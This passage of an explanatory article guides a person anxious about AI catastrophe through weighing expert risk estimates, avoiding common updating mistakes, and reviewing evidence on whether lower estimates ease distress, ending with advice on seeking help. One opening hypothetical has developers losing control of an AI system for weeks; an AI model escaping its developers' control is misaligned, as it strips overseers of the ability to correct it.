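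Evidence about control should count for more. Suppose developers lost control of a system and struggled for weeks to get it back, and the newcomer judged this twice as likely if the world was heading for catastrophe as if it wasn't. The newcomer's estimate would rise from 20% to 33%. If developers instead contained ever stronger systems for several years without a serious failure, and the newcomer judged that half as likely if the world was heading for catastrophe, the estimate would fall from 20% to 11%.

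### Common mistakes

A newcomer who wants comfort can add the sceptic, average the odds and stop at 7%. One who trusts the fear more than the procedure can look up the author's most extreme statement, 99.9%, give it a quarter of the weight and use the same rule to get 55%. Either choice might be defensible, but changing the rule or the list after seeing the first answer is a warning sign. A newcomer who has done this should keep both answers and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

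The newcomer can also easily count one opinion twice. If they add their own 95% to the four sources as a fifth opinion with equal weight, the average of the probabilities rises from 34% to 46%, even though they got the 95% from the author. Adding a second book by one of the author's close colleagues would have the same effect. Two entries on the list should share one weight if both would probably change when one person changed their mind.

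Double counting can also make the result too low. If the newcomer treats LEAP and AIRO, which overlap, as a single source and gives the author a tenth of the weight, the average of the probabilities rises from 22% to 25%.

Recalculating after every headline distorts the estimate more gradually. Suppose twelve articles appear about one researcher's resignation, and each persuades the newcomer to raise the odds by a fifth. Together they multiply the odds by about nine, taking the estimate from 20% to 69%, even though only one thing has happened. A newcomer can spot this mistake by checking whether the estimate has moved while all four sources have stayed the same. Reviewing the estimate only on two fixed dates a year, unless something extraordinary happens, would prevent most of the error.

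People who do the arithmetic carefully may start to treat the result as more precise than it is. Someone who feels relieved when their estimate falls from 22% to 19% is reacting to a difference smaller than the gap between the two averaging rules. A change that wouldn't affect any decision isn't a reason for relief or alarm.

Finally, the newcomer may replace one guru with another. After a good interview with the sceptic, the danger seems silly, and the newcomer drops from 95% to 1%. This feels like recovering from a mistake, but the newcomer is still relying almost entirely on one person. If the three groups still average 14%, a 1% estimate gives the sceptic 94% of the weight, the same share that someone at 90% gives the author.

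### Whether a lower estimate eases distress

Nobody seems to have tested whether lowering a person's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe makes them less distressed. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, found few studies of any treatment for anxiety about AI. But demand for help is growing. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI, even with clients who don't work in technology.

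The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given people estimates of their own risk of cancer. Bayne, Fairey and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies in *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*. Right after hearing their figure, 87% of people could repeat it exactly, but fewer than half believed it. Most of those who didn't thought their real risk was higher. In one study, 72 students put their risk of breast cancer at 56% on average. Two weeks after receiving a personal estimate, they put it at 28%, still about 11 points above the figure they had been given. Worry about cancer fell in three of the thirteen trials that measured it and didn't change significantly in the other ten.

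So it is quite normal for a newcomer to calculate 20% but still feel that 60% is closer to the truth. The same review is mildly reassuring, since none of the thirteen trials found a significant overall increase in worry.

Some evidence suggests that correcting an overestimate helps. *Long-Term Evaluation of Women Referred to a Breast Cancer Family History Clinic* reports that at a Manchester clinic, the share of women with an accurate view of their own risk rose from 12% to 67% within three months of counselling. In a separate analysis of 500 women, worry fell among those who had overestimated their risk but not among the others, as we would expect if the number itself brought relief.

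Other studies don't fit this explanation so well. In *Changes in psychological distress after cancer genetic counselling*, worry about breast cancer fell whatever level of risk the women were told they had, so the conversation may have helped more than the risk figure. *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception and mental health* (Watson, Lloyd and colleagues, 1999) followed 282 women with a family history of breast cancer and found no change in their distress about cancer after counselling.

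Beliefs about a danger can affect worry. *Coronavirus Perceptions And Economic Anxiety* (2020), an experiment from the start of the pandemic, found that information about how deadly and contagious the virus was changed how much people worried about the economy. Anxious people also tend to overestimate the chance of bad events (*Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* reports a correlation of at least 0.3), but the link seems to be indirect. Correcting the estimate may therefore leave much of the anxiety in place.

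Another reason to expect only modest relief with AI is that the newcomer can revise how likely extinction seems, but not how bad it would be. *High‐intensity mindfulness and cognitive behavioral group therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites evidence that patients' symptoms ease as they come to see embarrassment as both less likely and less harmful, whereas extinction is as bad at 20% as it was at 95%. A 20% chance is also far above any risk of death that most people accept in daily life. And the newcomer's figure comes from four sources that disagree, while the women in the cancer studies got theirs from a clinician or a tested formula.

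### If the fear doesn't follow the number

People can become less distressed without changing their minds about the danger. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, describe an eight-week online programme that never questioned how serious climate change is. In a pilot trial with 60 people, those who took the programme ended up 0.79 standard deviations less distressed than those on a waiting list, which psychologists consider a fairly large effect. They didn't become less active on climate issues. One reported a "sober concern" in place of "doomsday panic". Only nine people agreed to be interviewed, by a researcher who had helped design the programme, so the interviews probably give a flattering picture and are weaker evidence than the trial.

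Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, tested a five-week course on 82 people with all kinds of worries. It reduced worry by 0.96 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, and it worked about as well without a therapist. An earlier version for worries about COVID-19 had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations in a trial with 670 people. Comparisons with a waiting list can exaggerate a treatment's benefits, because people on the list know they aren't getting help yet. Neither trial was about AI, but the course's methods don't depend on what people are worried about.

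Participants in the course first kept a diary of their worries and marked which ones were useful. A newcomer's diary might include "Should I change my degree?" and "Will a company lose control of its AI next year?" They can work on the first by listing the options and choosing a next step. They can do almost nothing about the second. For worries like that, the course teaches people to notice the thought without following it, then turn to something that matters to them.

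The course also teaches people to limit or delay their checking, because checking brings brief relief that makes them want to check again. For AI anxiety, Jo similarly suggests picking a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching before bed or when anxiety is high. The two review dates a year that keep headlines from swaying the estimate can also help limit checking.

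Setting aside a fixed time for worrying is another option. This seems to help people without an anxiety disorder, but early research didn't find that it helped people with generalised anxiety disorder, whose main symptom is excessive worry (Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues, 2024, *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective*).

Repeating this procedure can become a way to avoid the fear. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* warns that people can avoid feeling a fear by reasoning about the feared outcome as if it were a puzzle to solve. A newcomer who has tried thirty sets of weights in one evening is probably no longer trying to learn about AI. They should write down the range, close the spreadsheet and wait for the next review date.

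Some people need more than self-help. Jo advises clinicians to look for lost sleep, worse performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people, and thoughts of suicide. Relying on a chatbot for comfort while avoiding friends or treatment is also a warning sign. Anyone whose fear of AI has started to disrupt their life in these ways should talk to a doctor or therapist, even if they haven't settled on a probability. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency service immediately.
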